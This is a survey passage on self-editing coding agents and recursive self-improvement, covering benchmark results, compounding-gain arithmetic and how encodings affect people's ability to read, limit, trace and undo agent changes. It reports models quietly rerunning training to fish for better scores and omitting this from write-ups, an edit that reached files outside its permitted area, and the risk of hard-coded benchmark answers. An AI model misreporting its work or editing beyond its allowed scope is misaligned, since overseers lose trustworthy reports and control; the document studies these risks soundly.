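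### What each rule requires of the encoding

Proof and testing place different demands on the way a system stores its procedures.

| | Proof | Testing |
|---|---|---|
| Interpreter | Exact rules for what every step does | A way to run the procedure and stop it after a time limit |
| Access to the procedure | Intensional | Extensional access is enough for a score, but reading the edit helps to catch copied answers |
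| Form of an edit | Small parts with known meanings, to keep proofs short | Separate edits, to show which one helped |
| Version control | The code that runs must match the code in the proof | The code that runs must match the frozen version that passed |

Tree calculus is well suited to proof because five rules describe everything its interpreter does. MeTTa also has a published semantics, but a proof about a MeTTa procedure cannot cover the Python code inside a grounded atom unless someone writes axioms for that code too. Proofs about prompts are much harder because the interpreter is a language model, so a proof would have to derive the effect of changing a sentence from arithmetic on the model's weights. Testing works the same way for all these encodings, which helps explain why designers of language-model agents rely on it.

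A system can also use proof to check that a change is correct and testing to measure its benefit. When EURISKO added an `EQ` check to the start of `EQUAL`, a short proof could have shown that the function would still return the same result for every input. Only running the changed function could show how much faster it was, because the speed-up came from a fault in Interlisp and could not be predicted from the normal rules of Lisp.

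## Language-model agents that edit their own source code

The best-tested self-editing agents of 2025 and 2026 keep their procedures in an ordinary code repository that contains the agent's scaffold. The language model edits the scaffold, while its own weights usually stay fixed. The survey *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026) lists several systems that retrain the model instead, including SSR, which gained 10.4 points on SWE-bench Verified through self-play and reinforcement learning.

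### One cycle, step by step

The Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) is a good example of how these systems work. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, started with a single Python agent built around Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It had two tools, one for running terminal commands and one for viewing or overwriting whole files. The system then ran 80 rounds of this cycle:

1. **Choose a parent.** The system keeps an archive of earlier agents. It picks one at random, favouring agents that score well and have few working children.
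2. **Read its failures.** A second model, OpenAI's o1, reads the parent's code and the record of a task it failed. It proposes one general improvement and writes it up like a bug report.
3. **Edit.** The parent receives the report as a coding task, in which the code to change is a copy of its own.
4. **Run.** The new agent attempts 10 benchmark tasks. If it can still edit code, it attempts 50 more.
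5. **Score.** Its score is the share of tasks it solves. On SWE-bench Verified, the most promising agents attempt another 140 tasks for a more accurate score.
6. **Store.** If the new agent runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if it scores lower than its parent.

The chance of becoming a parent is proportional to this weight, where the score is a fraction between 0 and 1:

```
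weight = 1 / (1 + e^(-10 × (score - 0.5)))  ×  1 / (1 + working children)
```

An agent that scores 50% and has no children gets a weight of 0.50. After four working children, its weight falls to 0.10, slightly below the 0.12 of a childless agent that scores only 30%. Weak agents therefore still have a chance of being selected as parents. This proved useful in the SWE-bench run, where the best agent's ancestors included two that scored lower than their own parents. A rule that kept only agents that outscored their parents would have discarded both.

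In step 2, the diagnosing model also saw the benchmark's private tests for judging each solution, so it could have told the agent to hard-code the answers, which would have undermined the results. Zhang and colleagues read the logs and the edits and found no sign of this.

### Why plain text works

Text is a poor encoding for programs by the standards of Looks and Goertzel. The Python procedure `def f(x): return 2 * x + 1` has 26 characters, including spaces. Deleting one character causes a syntax error in 18 cases and has no effect in five, where the character is an unnecessary space. The other three deletions leave valid syntax, but two of the resulting procedures stop with an error when given a number, and the third returns 2 for every input.

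A language model trained on code rarely proposes edits like these. It has learned what working code looks like from a huge number of programs, so when asked to triple a number, it changes the 2 to a 3. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes the models used this way in an earlier method, Evolution through Large Models, as "intelligent mutation operators". Looks and Goertzel wanted an encoding in which most small edits are sensible. Here the encoding still allows the bad edits, but the model avoids most of them. The model can also use comments and variable names, which mean little to an interpreter but indicate what the code is for, much as EURISKO's slots did.

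*Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (Ren, Rong and colleagues, 2026) reports how often a model's edits worked. In one run, DeepSeek-V4-Flash made 48 edits to an agent's code. Automatic checks rejected seven, six of them by mistake. Ren and colleagues also tested seven edited versions of the same parent agent on 60 tasks. The parent had solved 60.0%. Six of the edited versions solved between 76.7% and 83.3%, but the seventh solved only 3.3%, so a single bad edit could disable the agent even though most of the model's edits were useful.

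### STOP and Gödel Agent

Two earlier systems had already used language models in this way. One was the Self-Taught Optimizer, or STOP (2023), which had a meta-agent, a program that uses a language model to produce other agents. According to Zhang and colleagues, STOP scored the meta-agent by the quality of the solutions that resulted, then used that score to update the meta-agent itself.

Gödel Agent (2024) was a single system that both solved tasks and modified itself. According to the survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), it modified itself by monkey patching, which means replacing a function in a program while it runs. The DGM, by contrast, edits a copy and leaves the parent intact.

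In both systems, a better score did not necessarily make the system better at editing itself. An agent may improve at answering mathematics questions without getting better at changing Python code. The DGM's designers avoided this problem by using coding tasks, so that the benchmark and the self-editing would require similar skills.

### The first large gains

*A Self-Improving Coding Agent* (Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison, 2025) describes SICA, an agent that edits its own codebase. SICA raised its score from 17% to 53% on a random subset of SWE-bench Verified and took slightly less time per problem. Much of the early improvement came from features that made file editing faster and the agent cheaper to run. The hardest part was getting the model to propose changes that were both new and feasible, and a poor early suggestion could hold back the rest of the run.

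The DGM's archive reduces that risk by letting the system return to an earlier agent. The system's score rose from 20.0% to 50.0% on SWE-bench Verified, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, a set of 225 programming exercises in six languages. Zhang and colleagues compared it with two simpler versions. In one, the original agent made every edit, so improvements to the agent never helped with later edits, and the score rose at first and then levelled off. The other had no archive and always edited the latest working agent, so one bad edit made further progress harder. The full system scored higher than either version on both benchmarks.

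A DGM run on SWE-bench took about two weeks and cost about $22,000, compared with about $10,000 for each simpler version. The better agents also used more computation per task than the original, and some of their improvements relied on it, such as making several attempts and asking a model to choose the best one. Part of the gain could therefore come from extra attempts, as it did in the memory experiments of Yu and colleagues.

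Other edits improved the tools. The first agent had to rewrite a whole file to change one line. The DGM gave it a tool that could view a range of lines and replace a single piece of text.

The improvements also carried over to other benchmarks and models. The agent from the SWE-bench run scored 28.9% on Polyglot, almost as much as the agent developed on Polyglot. Moving the Polyglot agent to SWE-bench gave a much smaller gain, from 20.0% to 24.5%. Hard-coded answers would not explain gains on a different benchmark. When the researchers replaced Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the original agent solved 19.0% of SWE-bench tasks and the improved one 59.5%. With o3-mini, the scores were 23.0% and 33.0%.

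### Hyperagents: making the editor editable

The DGM was limited outside coding because getting better at another kind of task, such as writing poetry, would not make an agent better at editing its own code. Another limit was that agents could not change the step that reads failures and proposes improvements, and people had written its prompt specifically for coding.

*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) puts two agents in one repository. A task agent does the work, and a meta agent may edit anything in the repository, including its own code, which is the sixth level of access (editing the editor). The meta agent receives the location of the code, the results of earlier versions and the number of rounds left.

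The meta agents used this freedom to keep records. One wrote a program that stored every version's scores and calculated whether recent versions were doing better than earlier ones. In a domain where the task was to predict whether a conference had accepted a research paper, it also noted that version 66 predicted acceptance for 94% of papers and that its accuracy had fallen to 52%, because an earlier edit had overcorrected a version that was too harsh. The meta agent then wrote explicit criteria for rejection. In the DGM, notes like this could not have changed how the system chose its next improvement, because the agent could not edit that step.

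In another domain, agents wrote reward functions, formulas that score a simulated four-legged robot's movements while it learns. The agents practised by writing reward functions for walking forward, and in the final test they had to write one that would make the robot raise its torso as high as possible. The scores below run from 0 to 1. Scores for the edited systems are medians of five runs, except the original DGM's coding score, which is that of the best agent in the earlier DGM experiment. The coding scores cover the full Polyglot benchmark.

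| System | Coding | Robot rewards | Paper decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0.084 | 0.060 | 0.0 |
| Hyperagents | 0.267 | 0.372 | 0.710 |
| Original meta agent makes every edit | – | 0.213 | 0.0 |
| No archive | – | 0.116 | 0.0 |
| Original DGM | 0.307 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| DGM customised by people for each domain | – | 0.348 | 0.590 |

In coding, the editable editor brought no visible advantage. Hyperagents rose from 0.084 to 0.267, and the DGM from 0.142 to 0.307. Outside coding, it helped a great deal. The fairest comparison is with the version in which the original meta agent made every edit, and Hyperagents did significantly better in both domains. Its lead over the customised DGM was not statistically significant, so the editable editor did about as well as one that people had adapted by hand, without needing that work.

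The robot-reward score rose from 0.060 to 0.372, but a simple formula that rewards only height scores 0.348, because the robot learns to stand as tall as it can. Most Hyperagents runs found formulas that made it jump instead. In paper decisions, the starting agent scored 0.0 because it gave its answers in the wrong format, so part of the improvement came from learning to use the right one.

Zhang and colleagues then tested whether the meta agents had become better editors in general. They took agents from the paper and robot runs, froze the meta agents, and gave them 50 rounds to build a grader for solutions to Olympiad mathematics problems. The best graders scored 0.630, compared with 0.0 when the original meta agent did the editing. Transferring only the meta agent gave a gain of 0.620, compared with 0.100 for transferring only the task agent, so the editing procedure was the part that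 transferred. The benefit was mainly speed, since a system starting from scratch reached 0.610 after 200 rounds.

In the main experiments, the agents could not change how the system chose parents. When they could also edit that rule, starting from random choice, the average score on the paper and robot tasks was 0.491, compared with 0.428 for purely random choice and 0.532 for the handwritten rule. None of these differences was statistically significant. A run of 100 rounds used about 33 million tokens for editing and 51 million for evaluation.

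### The Mendel Gödel Machine: more evidence for each edit

The Huxley-Gödel Machine (HGM), a successor to the DGM, changed how the system chooses parents. It adds up the successes and failures of an agent and all its descendants, so an agent with a modest score can be chosen often if its descendants do well.

*Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) keeps this rule but changes the information given to the editor. The DGM and HGM base each edit on one failed task. The Mendel Gödel Machine (MGM) can also show the editor two tasks attempted by the same agent, or one task attempted by two agents from different lines of descent. If the second agent succeeded, the first looks for what the second did differently and adapts the idea to its own code. The system does not copy files from one agent to the other.

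Comparing failures might help an editor find a fault. Suppose a failed task depended on five parts of the scaffold, one of them faulty. An editor that picks one of the five at random finds the fault one time in five. If a second failure had the same cause and depended on only two of those five parts, the fault must be in one of those two, so the chance rises to one in two. If the two failures had different causes, the comparison could mislead the editor.

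Liu and colleagues ran HGM and MGM from the same starting agent with Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a fairly small open-weight model. Each system got 200 task attempts and 24 edits.

| Benchmark subset | Starting agent | HGM | MGM |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 68.3% | 73.3% | 78.3% |
| Polyglot | 50.8% | 77.9% | 93.2% |

MGM's lead on the 60-task SWE-bench subset is only three tasks and could be luck. Its lead on Polyglot is more convincing. But when the researchers removed the comparison between agents, MGM scored 74.6% on Polyglot, below HGM, which makes no comparisons. Either the remaining comparison lowers the score by itself, or scores vary by several points from run to run. The researchers acknowledge that high costs limited the number of runs. With eight H100 processors, MGM took about 40 hours on Polyglot and 96 on SWE-bench, roughly as long as HGM.

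The edits carried over to harder tasks. The scaffold developed on Polyglot raised the score on SWE-bench Pro from 16.7% to 26.7%, while HGM's scaffold lowered it to 13.3%. A scaffold developed on SWE-bench Verified with Qwen also raised the score of a different model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, from 45.0% to 75.0%, compared with 70.0% for HGM's scaffold.

*Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) lists SWE-bench Verified scores of 78.3% for MGM, 56.7% for HGM and 50.0% for the DGM, and notes that the systems used different models. MGM's starting agent scored 68.3% before its first edit. MGM's higher final score therefore does not show that it is a much better editor than the DGM.

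### Choosing edits without running benchmark tasks

Evaluation is often the most expensive part of the cycle. In November 2026, Ren and colleagues presented ELITE, which improves an agent without testing new versions on benchmark tasks along the way. In each of ten rounds, a language model reads the current agent's code and lists seven weaknesses. The system makes seven copies of the agent, and each copy fixes one weakness. An integrator, also a language model, compares the edits, decides which are compatible, and combines the best of them into one new version.

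Two automatic gates check the code. The first confirms that each copy compiles, loads its tools and changes only permitted files. The second also runs the combined version through a few scripted situations to check, for instance, that its messages come in the right order. If the combined version fails, the system keeps the current agent.

In one round, the first copy made the terminal tool report the exit code, which shows whether a command failed. Another made the tool read output continuously, so that it no longer froze on long output. On a command that printed 100,000 lines and then failed with code 7, the first copy froze, and the second returned all the lines but not the code. The version that combined the two changes returned all the lines and the code.

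The table gives average scores over three runs with DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

| System | SWE-bench Pro | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot | Hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 60.0% | 64.0% | 64.0% | – | – |
| DGM | 86.7% | 63.3% | 62.7% | 43.2 | $45 |
| HGM | 88.3% | 65.3% | 64.7% | 15.7 | $30 |
| ELITE | 85.6% | 73.3% | 69.3% | 4.9 | $8 |

The DGM and HGM used the 60 SWE-bench Pro tasks to guide their search, so selection error probably inflates their scores in the first column. On the two benchmarks that none of the systems had used, only ELITE clearly improved. A variant of ELITE tested all seven copies on 30 of the Pro tasks and kept the best one, which raised its Pro score to 91.7% but lowered the other two scores to 70.0% and 62.0%. This was a single run, but it also suggests selection error and fits the pattern that RRSI's designers found.

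ELITE still needs the gates. Without them, its average over the three benchmarks fell to 52.0%, below the starting agent's 62.7%. The gates also miss changes that work but make the agent worse. In one run, two of the five accepted updates lowered the score on the Pro tasks, and the system had no way to detect this. The agent still finished that run at 86.7%.

With Qwen-3.7-Plus, ELITE scored 45.6% on the Pro tasks, further behind the DGM's 50.0% and HGM's 48.3%, but it again had the highest average on the other two benchmarks. In a separate run with Claude Opus 5.5 and a more developed starting scaffold, ELITE raised the Pro score from 71.7% to 83.3%, SWE-bench Verified from 70.0% to 78.0% (four more tasks out of 50) and Polyglot from 72.0% to 78.0% (three more out of 50).

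### What each agent can and cannot edit

| System | Can edit | Cannot edit | Does the gain carry over? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SICA | Its own codebase | The model's weights | The gain from 17% to 53% is for SWE-bench Verified only |
| DGM | Its prompts, tools and workflow | The model, the step that proposes improvements, the choice of parents, the archive and the benchmark | Yes, to another benchmark and two other models |
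| Hyperagents | The task agent and the meta agent | The model, the tasks, the evaluator, the number of rounds and, in the main experiments, the choice of parents | Yes, to a new robot task, and the meta agent also helped in a new domain |
| MGM | Its scaffold | The model, the benchmark, and the rules for choosing parents and evidence | Yes, to two other benchmarks and two other models |
| ELITE | Its prompts, tools and control code | The model, the gates, the benchmark and the code that runs the rounds | Yes, to two other benchmarks and between the two models tested |

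The systems enforce these limits in different ways. The DGM and Hyperagents ran their agents in sandboxes, closed environments that restrict what a program can reach. ELITE also uses sandboxes, and its prompts tell the agent not to touch the tests or the code that runs the rounds. The prompts alone would not have been enough, because the first gate still had to reject one edit that changed a file outside the permitted area.

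### Text compared with trees and graphs

None of the DGM, Hyperagents, MGM and ELITE papers tests the same agent in two encodings. Their baselines vary the search or the editor, but the agent is always a Python repository. Ren and colleagues mention GPTSwarm, which represents agents as graphs and optimises them, but did not compare it with ELITE. The evidence for each encoding therefore comes from very different experiments.

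| Encoding | Source of edits | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Lisp divided among slots (EURISKO) | Handwritten rules | More useful edits than with long pieces of Lisp, in the history of one project |
| Trees in normal form | Automatic search | A closer match between the size of an edit and its effect, shown for Boolean formulas |
| Combinator trees | Programs that inspect other programs | Proofs and demonstrations of inspection, with no measured self-improvement |
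| Typed atom graphs (Hyperon) | Rewrite rules and a language model | Working self-edits, with no measured self-improvement |
| Text repositories | A language model trained on code | Higher benchmark scores, many of which carry over |

Systems that edit their procedures as text have by far the strongest results, but they also had the strongest editor. EURISKO's rules contained very little knowledge of programming, and these results don't show how well a modern language model would have edited EURISKO's slots. The closest to a direct comparison is the test of Synapse, in which structured repairs did slightly better than simpler text editing. That test used skills written in English, so it is weak evidence about code.

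A practical weakness of text is that its parts have no addresses. An editor can name the exact node to change in a tree, but in a file it has to quote the text to replace, which may occur several times. Lisp's `subst` changed every match. The editing tool in Hyperagents makes no change if it finds more than one, and the agent has to quote more of the surrounding code. One of ELITE's copies accepted close matches, and when asked to replace `timeout_s`, which was not in the file, it replaced `timeout_ms`. The integrator narrowed the rule so that the tool ignored only spaces at the ends of lines.

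A parser can turn Python text into a syntax tree at any time, so the choice of encoding is less stark than it looks. Another of ELITE's copies did this after every edit to a Python file, so that syntax errors would be reported to the agent immediately. A fair test of the encodings could build on this by giving one language model the same Python agent as text, as a tree with numbered nodes, and as a graph that links each function to the code that uses it, with the same limit on edits. Keeping the programming language the same matters because a model has been trained on far more Python than MeTTa and might edit a MeTTa graph badly for that reason alone. The researchers would then count the edits that changed only what was intended and compare the final agents on new tasks.

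## When editable procedures lead to recursive self-improvement

Agents that edited their own code improved at benchmark tasks, and some also became better at editing other agents. In recursive self-improvement, this would continue, with each round of changes helping the system make the next. An argument that starts from editable procedures and ends there needs five premises:

1. The system can represent the procedures that matter most to its abilities.
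2. It can find better versions of them.
3. It can recognise which versions are better.
4. The better versions also improve its search for further changes.
5. Returns do not fall too fast.

A good encoding gives a system access to its procedures, makes edits less work to try and check, and can let the system modify the editor itself. It has much less effect on how many improvements are left to find.

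The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Wu, Xu and colleagues, September 2026) warns that repeated optimisation alone does not make improvement recursive. It concludes that systems can keep useful changes and, in limited settings, get better at producing the next ones. Existing studies do not establish unrestricted or reliably accelerating self-improvement.

### Procedures the agent cannot read

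An agent can rewrite its prompts and tools, but the language model does most of the reasoning, and the agent cannot read the procedures in the model's weights. If those procedures largely determine what the agent can do, rewriting its prompts and tools will not improve it much.

Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) roughly compare the two in *TasteVal*, which measures how well models plan AI experiments. The model under test designs each experiment and interprets the results, while a separate coding agent, the same in every run, writes and runs the code. The model's score is the computing time a human expert needs to reach a result divided by the computing time the model needs to reach the same result. This ratio is called a compute multiplier, and a model with a multiplier of 2 needs half the expert's computing time.

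Changing the model raised the multiplier far more than changing the scaffold did. On four tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 had a multiplier of 0.14 and the newer Opus 5.0 had one of 1.12, eight times as high. In a separate comparison, Jaffe and Sherburn changed the scaffold so that Opus 5.0 had to keep thinking while its experiments ran. This made its multiplier 1.38 times as high, though the difference could be due to chance, and added 53% to the cost. They tried only one scaffold change, so an agent that searched for good scaffolds might gain more.

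An agent can change its weights without reading them. Training code is ordinary text, so the agent can edit it, run it and test the resulting model. In an example from Jaffe and Sherburn, an agent chooses 500 million tokens (word fragments) of training text from a pool of about 5 billion in nine languages, and a fixed program trains a small model on the selection. The agent might get a better model by leaving out spam and cookie notices, without looking at any weights.

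If this reply is right, the first premise still holds, but the agent's changes are harder to isolate and test. An edit to a sales routine can change one step without affecting the others, but an edit to the training data may change every weight in the new model. The agent has to train the model before it can test the change, which takes much more computing power than running a script. It can experiment on small models instead, though a change that helps a small model may not help a large one.

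Training code is only part of what produces a new model. The research group Epoch AI has listed over sixty tasks involved in an AI company's research. An agent can edit a training script, but it can't edit a researcher's method for choosing a problem or diagnosing a failed training run if nobody has written that method down.

### Building a successor and rewriting oneself

People use the term "recursive self-improvement" for two different processes. In one, a system such as the Darwin Gödel Machine rewrites its own code. In the other, a model at an AI company helps staff write the code and run the experiments for a separate, future model, and people decide whether to train and release it.

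The company's model does not need a description of itself to do this, since it could do the same work on a competitor's model. Progress at AI companies is therefore weak evidence that a system benefits from access to its own procedures. A coding agent's failure to improve its scaffold is also weak evidence that the model inside it could not help design a better model.

In an October 2026 interview covered in Big Technology's *Far from RSI?*, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, described recursive self-improvement (RSI) "loops along with AI researchers" in various parts of model development. But he said that Google was "pretty far from the end state of RSI", in which AI would improve itself without human involvement.

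The two processes would merge if a system controlled its own training code, decided when to run it and handed control to the resulting model. The loop would then include the system's weights, even though the system still could not read them.

### Finding better versions

A system that can edit its own procedures still needs good ideas for improving them. EURISKO could edit its own control code, but its attempts always caused bugs. Language models propose far better edits, but it is not yet known whether they can find improvements beyond what people already know.

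Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, describe a test of this. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each received 3,000 hours of GPU time and a strong existing method for post-training, the stage that refines a model after its initial training. They had to invent a better method. The researchers compared the results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent human invention in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the SDPO paper.

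GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain on a generous reading, but it made training much slower. At similar training times, the figure fell to 15%, and Sol seems to have got even that by copying earlier techniques. Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

The SDPO paper was probably in the training data of two newer models, but both still fell short of its results. GPT-6 Astra did best, with a method it derived from a partial reconstruction of SDPO. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO but gave up after several experiments went badly. Good ideas were therefore difficult to implement as well as to come up with.

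Models look much stronger in *TasteVal*, where they could use any permitted method to get a high score. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts, at least two for each of eight tasks, and compared each model with the best human attempt. Experts and models had the same coding agent and limit of 40 hours on one H100 processor. Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37).

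The winning methods were mostly familiar ones. Jaffe and Sherburn had a model sort 540 of the models' submissions by originality:

- **Tuned:** a known recipe with adjusted settings.
- **Composed:** a new combination of known parts.
- **Modified:** a known part with a changed structure.
- **Invented:** at least one part that does not exist in the literature.

None of the 540 counted as invented, and neither did any of about 1,600 further experiments from the best runs. But none of the human experts' submissions counted as invented either, with 72% composed, 20% tuned and 8% modified. The tasks may have rewarded good combinations more than new ideas.

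A self-editing system can improve a lot by combining known parts, and an encoding with clearly separated parts makes this easier. The Darwin Gödel Machine, for example, gave itself a better file-editing tool without needing new theory. Further improvement becomes difficult if the system runs out of known ideas before it can produce its own.

### Recognising better versions

Owen and Bye also found that both models reported misleading results. When the models could not make progress, they repeated nearly identical training runs until random variation produced a better score. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its write-up mentioned them only in passing. Sol's did not mention them at all. An agent that chose its own next version this way would be relying on chance and misinforming anyone who trusted its reports.

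Some of the experts in *TasteVal* were more careful than Fable 5.1. In the strongest human runs that Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, the expert first measured how much results varied between identical runs, then ignored any single improvement smaller than that variation. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed. It also tended to put several training runs into one experiment, whereas the experts usually changed one thing at a time.

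Both tests provided a clear measure of success, which researchers often have to work out for themselves. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method on four tasks, Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With so few tasks, the fall was not statistically significant, and the comparison favored the experts, who had seen the scores. The model usually built its own test set, often from public data it selected as a likely match for the hidden test.

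Research on an open question may have no score. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reports two case studies in which agents had six days and thousands of dollars of computing to answer the central question of an unpublished paper. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the papers' original authors rejected both results.

People do not always agree on which research directions to choose. Anthropic built a benchmark from 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals, each labelled with the proposal that experienced researchers preferred. Although Anthropic looked for cases where people agree, it estimates that a human researcher would match the labels only 77% of the time. A system that learned to choose research directions from human preferences would inherit some of that disagreement.

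An editable encoding lets a system see what changed and restore the old version, but it cannot show which of the two is better.

### Comparing the improver with the improved improver

Suppose the office agent rewrites its own repair procedure and then produces better sales reports. To find out whether it has also become a better improver, the assessor needs a new improvement task:

1. Save the original agent and the modified one, and stop both from changing further.
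2. Give each an identical copy of a third agent that neither has seen, such as one that writes faulty stock reports.
3. Allow both the same language model, computing time and number of edits.
4. Test the two repaired stock agents on tasks that neither improver has seen.

If the stock agent starts with a success rate of 40%, the original office agent might raise it to 50% and the modified one to 55%. The modified agent's gain is then one and a half times the original's. If both reach 50%, the rewrite has not made the office agent better at improving other agents, even if its sales reports have improved. The assessor should repeat the comparison with several different targets, because one result could be luck.

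To compare how well the original and modified agents make improvements, both need the same starting point. If each worked on itself instead, the modified agent would start from a higher score, where further gains might be harder to find, so a smaller gain would not show that it was worse at improving.

One successful comparison also establishes only one step of self-improvement. For the process to continue, the modified agent has to produce a third version that beats it on another new improvement task, and so on. In the Hyperagents experiment, edited meta agents outperformed the original in a new domain, which is good evidence for one such step but not for a long sequence.

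*TasteVal* applies the same principle to whole models by giving every model the same tasks, coding agent and computing limit. From December 2025, the compute multiplier of the best models doubled about every 3.0 months, compared with every 14.0 months before that. Later models clearly experiment more efficiently. But companies trained those models, and the benchmark does not measure how much of the improvement came from earlier models' work.

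The final scores rose more slowly, doubling every 14.6 months with no sign of acceleration when measured by how far models improved on a weak starting solution within the 40 hours. A model that matches the expert's result in 20 hours gets a multiplier of 2, whether or not it improves on that result in the remaining 20. Models' speed at reaching the expert's level was improving faster than their ability to surpass it.

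The comparison also depends on whether the budget is measured in computing time or money. An average run with Opus 5.5 cost $282, while an average expert attempt cost $9,123, including pay. With equal spending, the model could make about 32 attempts for each human one, but it would then have to pick the best without being misled by chance.

### How gains compound

Even if every version is a better improver than the last, the total gain may be small. Let the first round bring a gain of *g*, and let each later gain be *r* times the one before. When *r* is not 1, the total after *n* rounds is

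```
g × (1 - r^n) / (1 - r)
```

With a first gain of 10 points, small differences in *r* lead to very different totals:

| Each gain compared with the last | Gain in round 10 | Total after 10 rounds | Total after 20 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 times | 0.02 | 20 | 20 |
| 0.9 times | 3.9 | 65 | 88 |
| The same | 10 | 100 | 200 |
| 1.1 times | 23.6 | 159 | 573 |

Suppose the first round of self-modification improves a system by 10 points. If each later gain is half the previous one, the total gain approaches 20 points. If each is 0.9 times the previous one, the total approaches 100. If each is 1.1 times the previous one, the total grows without limit, and the second ten rounds add more than twice as much as the first ten.

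The ratio *r* of each round's gain to the previous round's depends on how much better the improver has become and how much harder the next improvement is to find. Suppose the first round gains 10 points, and an unchanged improver would gain only 0.6 times as much in each round as in the one before, because it makes the easy changes first. Its total gain would approach 25 points. If it also became 20% more effective each round, *r* would be 1.2 × 0.6 = 0.72, and the total would approach about 36 points.

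The extra 11 points come from recursive self-improvement, but the gains still shrink toward zero. The system would have to become about 67% more effective every round to keep them from shrinking. A process can therefore be recursive even if its gains shrink, and growing gains may come from a larger budget rather than from recursion.

A system that can edit its own editing procedure can become better at improving itself. The way its procedures are encoded has less effect on how hard the remaining improvements are, although a library of shared functions might keep some later ones within reach. A tidier encoding will not make the remaining improvements easy if they need a new idea or a much larger experiment.

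Percentage scores are a poor way to look for compounding because they stop at 100. A system that started at 20%, gained 10 points in the first round and made each later gain a tenth larger than the last would reach 100% in its seventh round. The time or money needed to reach a fixed result has no such ceiling, and tracking it also shows whether rounds are getting slower. If each gain is 1.1 times the last but each round takes 1.5 times as long as the one before, the rate of progress falls by about 27% per round.

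### Signs of acceleration at Google DeepMind

In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported no significant overall speed-up in its AI research. The findings, described in the Russian news article *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ* (2026), came from a safety report on the model Gemini 4 Argon and drew on a survey of 12 senior managers and specialists. AI wrote more than 75% of the company's production code. The share of code changes that agents handled on their own rose from 7.5% in April to 11.9% in September, but the rest still needed human work.

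DeepMind also tracks Gemini's progress with an index built from 92 benchmarks. The index rose by 0.091 points a month before April 2026 and by 0.118 afterwards, about 30% faster, but the difference was not statistically significant. Argon scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more investment and computing power. People still had the main role in choosing research directions, designing experiments and diagnosing problems in training.

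By contrast, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, told the Financial Times in late November that self-improvement was driving the recent leap in Gemini's abilities, according to Mathur's *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI* (2026). Mint's *Google AI models are improving themselves, says DeepMind chief* (2026) explains that this means AI systems are helping to develop future models. Neither article gives a figure for the effect.

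Both statements could be true. Google released more models after Argon, so Kavukcuoglu may have seen progress that came too late for the October report. Or AI may have done a large share of the research while improvements became harder to find. If AI doubled the useful research produced each month, but each improvement took twice as much research as before, the index would rise at the same rate even though AI was a major factor in the gains.

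The October report deserves more weight on whether progress is accelerating because it compares rates over time, whereas in the interview an executive explains the company's success. A better test would be to give an older and a newer Gemini the same research problem and budget, then compare the models they produced.

Most of the researchers interviewed for a Gladstone AI report, including some at Anthropic and DeepMind, expected recursive self-improvement to emerge within 3 to 12 months, according to Hindustan Times' *Sundar Pichai says AI now influences almost all code at Google*.

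### The threshold for self-sustaining progress

Jaffe and Sherburn used *TasteVal* to estimate what it would take for AI research to sustain itself. They started from an economic model by Cunningham and colleagues, which uses the Epoch Capabilities Index as its measure of general ability. In that model, progress in algorithms becomes self-sustaining if each extra point on the index raises research effort by more than about 17% (0.154 on a logarithmic scale). Cunningham and colleagues estimate the actual increase at about 9% (0.09 on the same scale), which is below that threshold.

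Their estimate left out skill at designing experiments. Since December 2025, the compute multiplier in *TasteVal* has doubled with every 4.6-point gain on the index, so each point makes the compute used for experiments about 16% more productive. When Jaffe and Sherburn added this effect and assumed that AI did all the research, progress became self-sustaining across most of Cunningham and colleagues' range of estimates for the value of better researchers.

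If human researchers still receive a third of research spending, progress sustains itself only in the upper half of that range, and not at all once experiments take more than about 30% of spending. Jaffe and Sherburn call these calculations naive extrapolations. The calculations assume that skill grows as fast in full-scale research as in tasks that run on a single processor and give quick, reliable scores.

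## How the representation affects control

An acceptance rule usually measures how well an agent does its tasks, so a system can pass every test and still become harder for people to control. An assessor can check for this by asking five questions about the system's procedures:

- Can people read the procedure?
- Can they predict what an edit will do?
- Can they limit what edits reach?
- Can they trace each change to whatever made it?
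- Can they undo a change?

Suppose the office agent also pays invoices and rewrites its payment routine. Its owner would want to see what the routine now does and know in advance whether the rewrite affects large invoices. The owner would also want to find out which edit caused a wrong payment, restore the old routine, and be sure that the agent cannot raise its own spending limit. How easy these things are depends partly on how the routine is encoded.

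### Four encodings compared

| Question | Weights | Source text | Combinator trees | Typed atom graphs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read? | Hardly, because each skill is spread over many numbers | Yes, because names and comments show what each part is for | With difficulty, because there are no names | Mostly, but not the code inside grounded atoms |
| Predict? | Rarely, because one number may serve many skills | Often for code, less often for prompts, because a model's responses vary | Exactly for a given input, because the interpreter has a few fixed rules, but a small edit may still have a large effect | Partly, because a query can find the rules that use an atom |
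| Limit? | Only as a whole, because no boundary surrounds a single skill | By file or by line, through checks outside the text | Well, because a program can use only what it contains or receives | Only with write permissions, because one operation can remove any atom |
| Trace? | Roughly, because training records show the data used but not what each example taught | Yes, because version control records who changed each line | Only with a separate log, because a simplifier may delete tags inside the tree | Yes, because a link can connect a rule to its author and tests |
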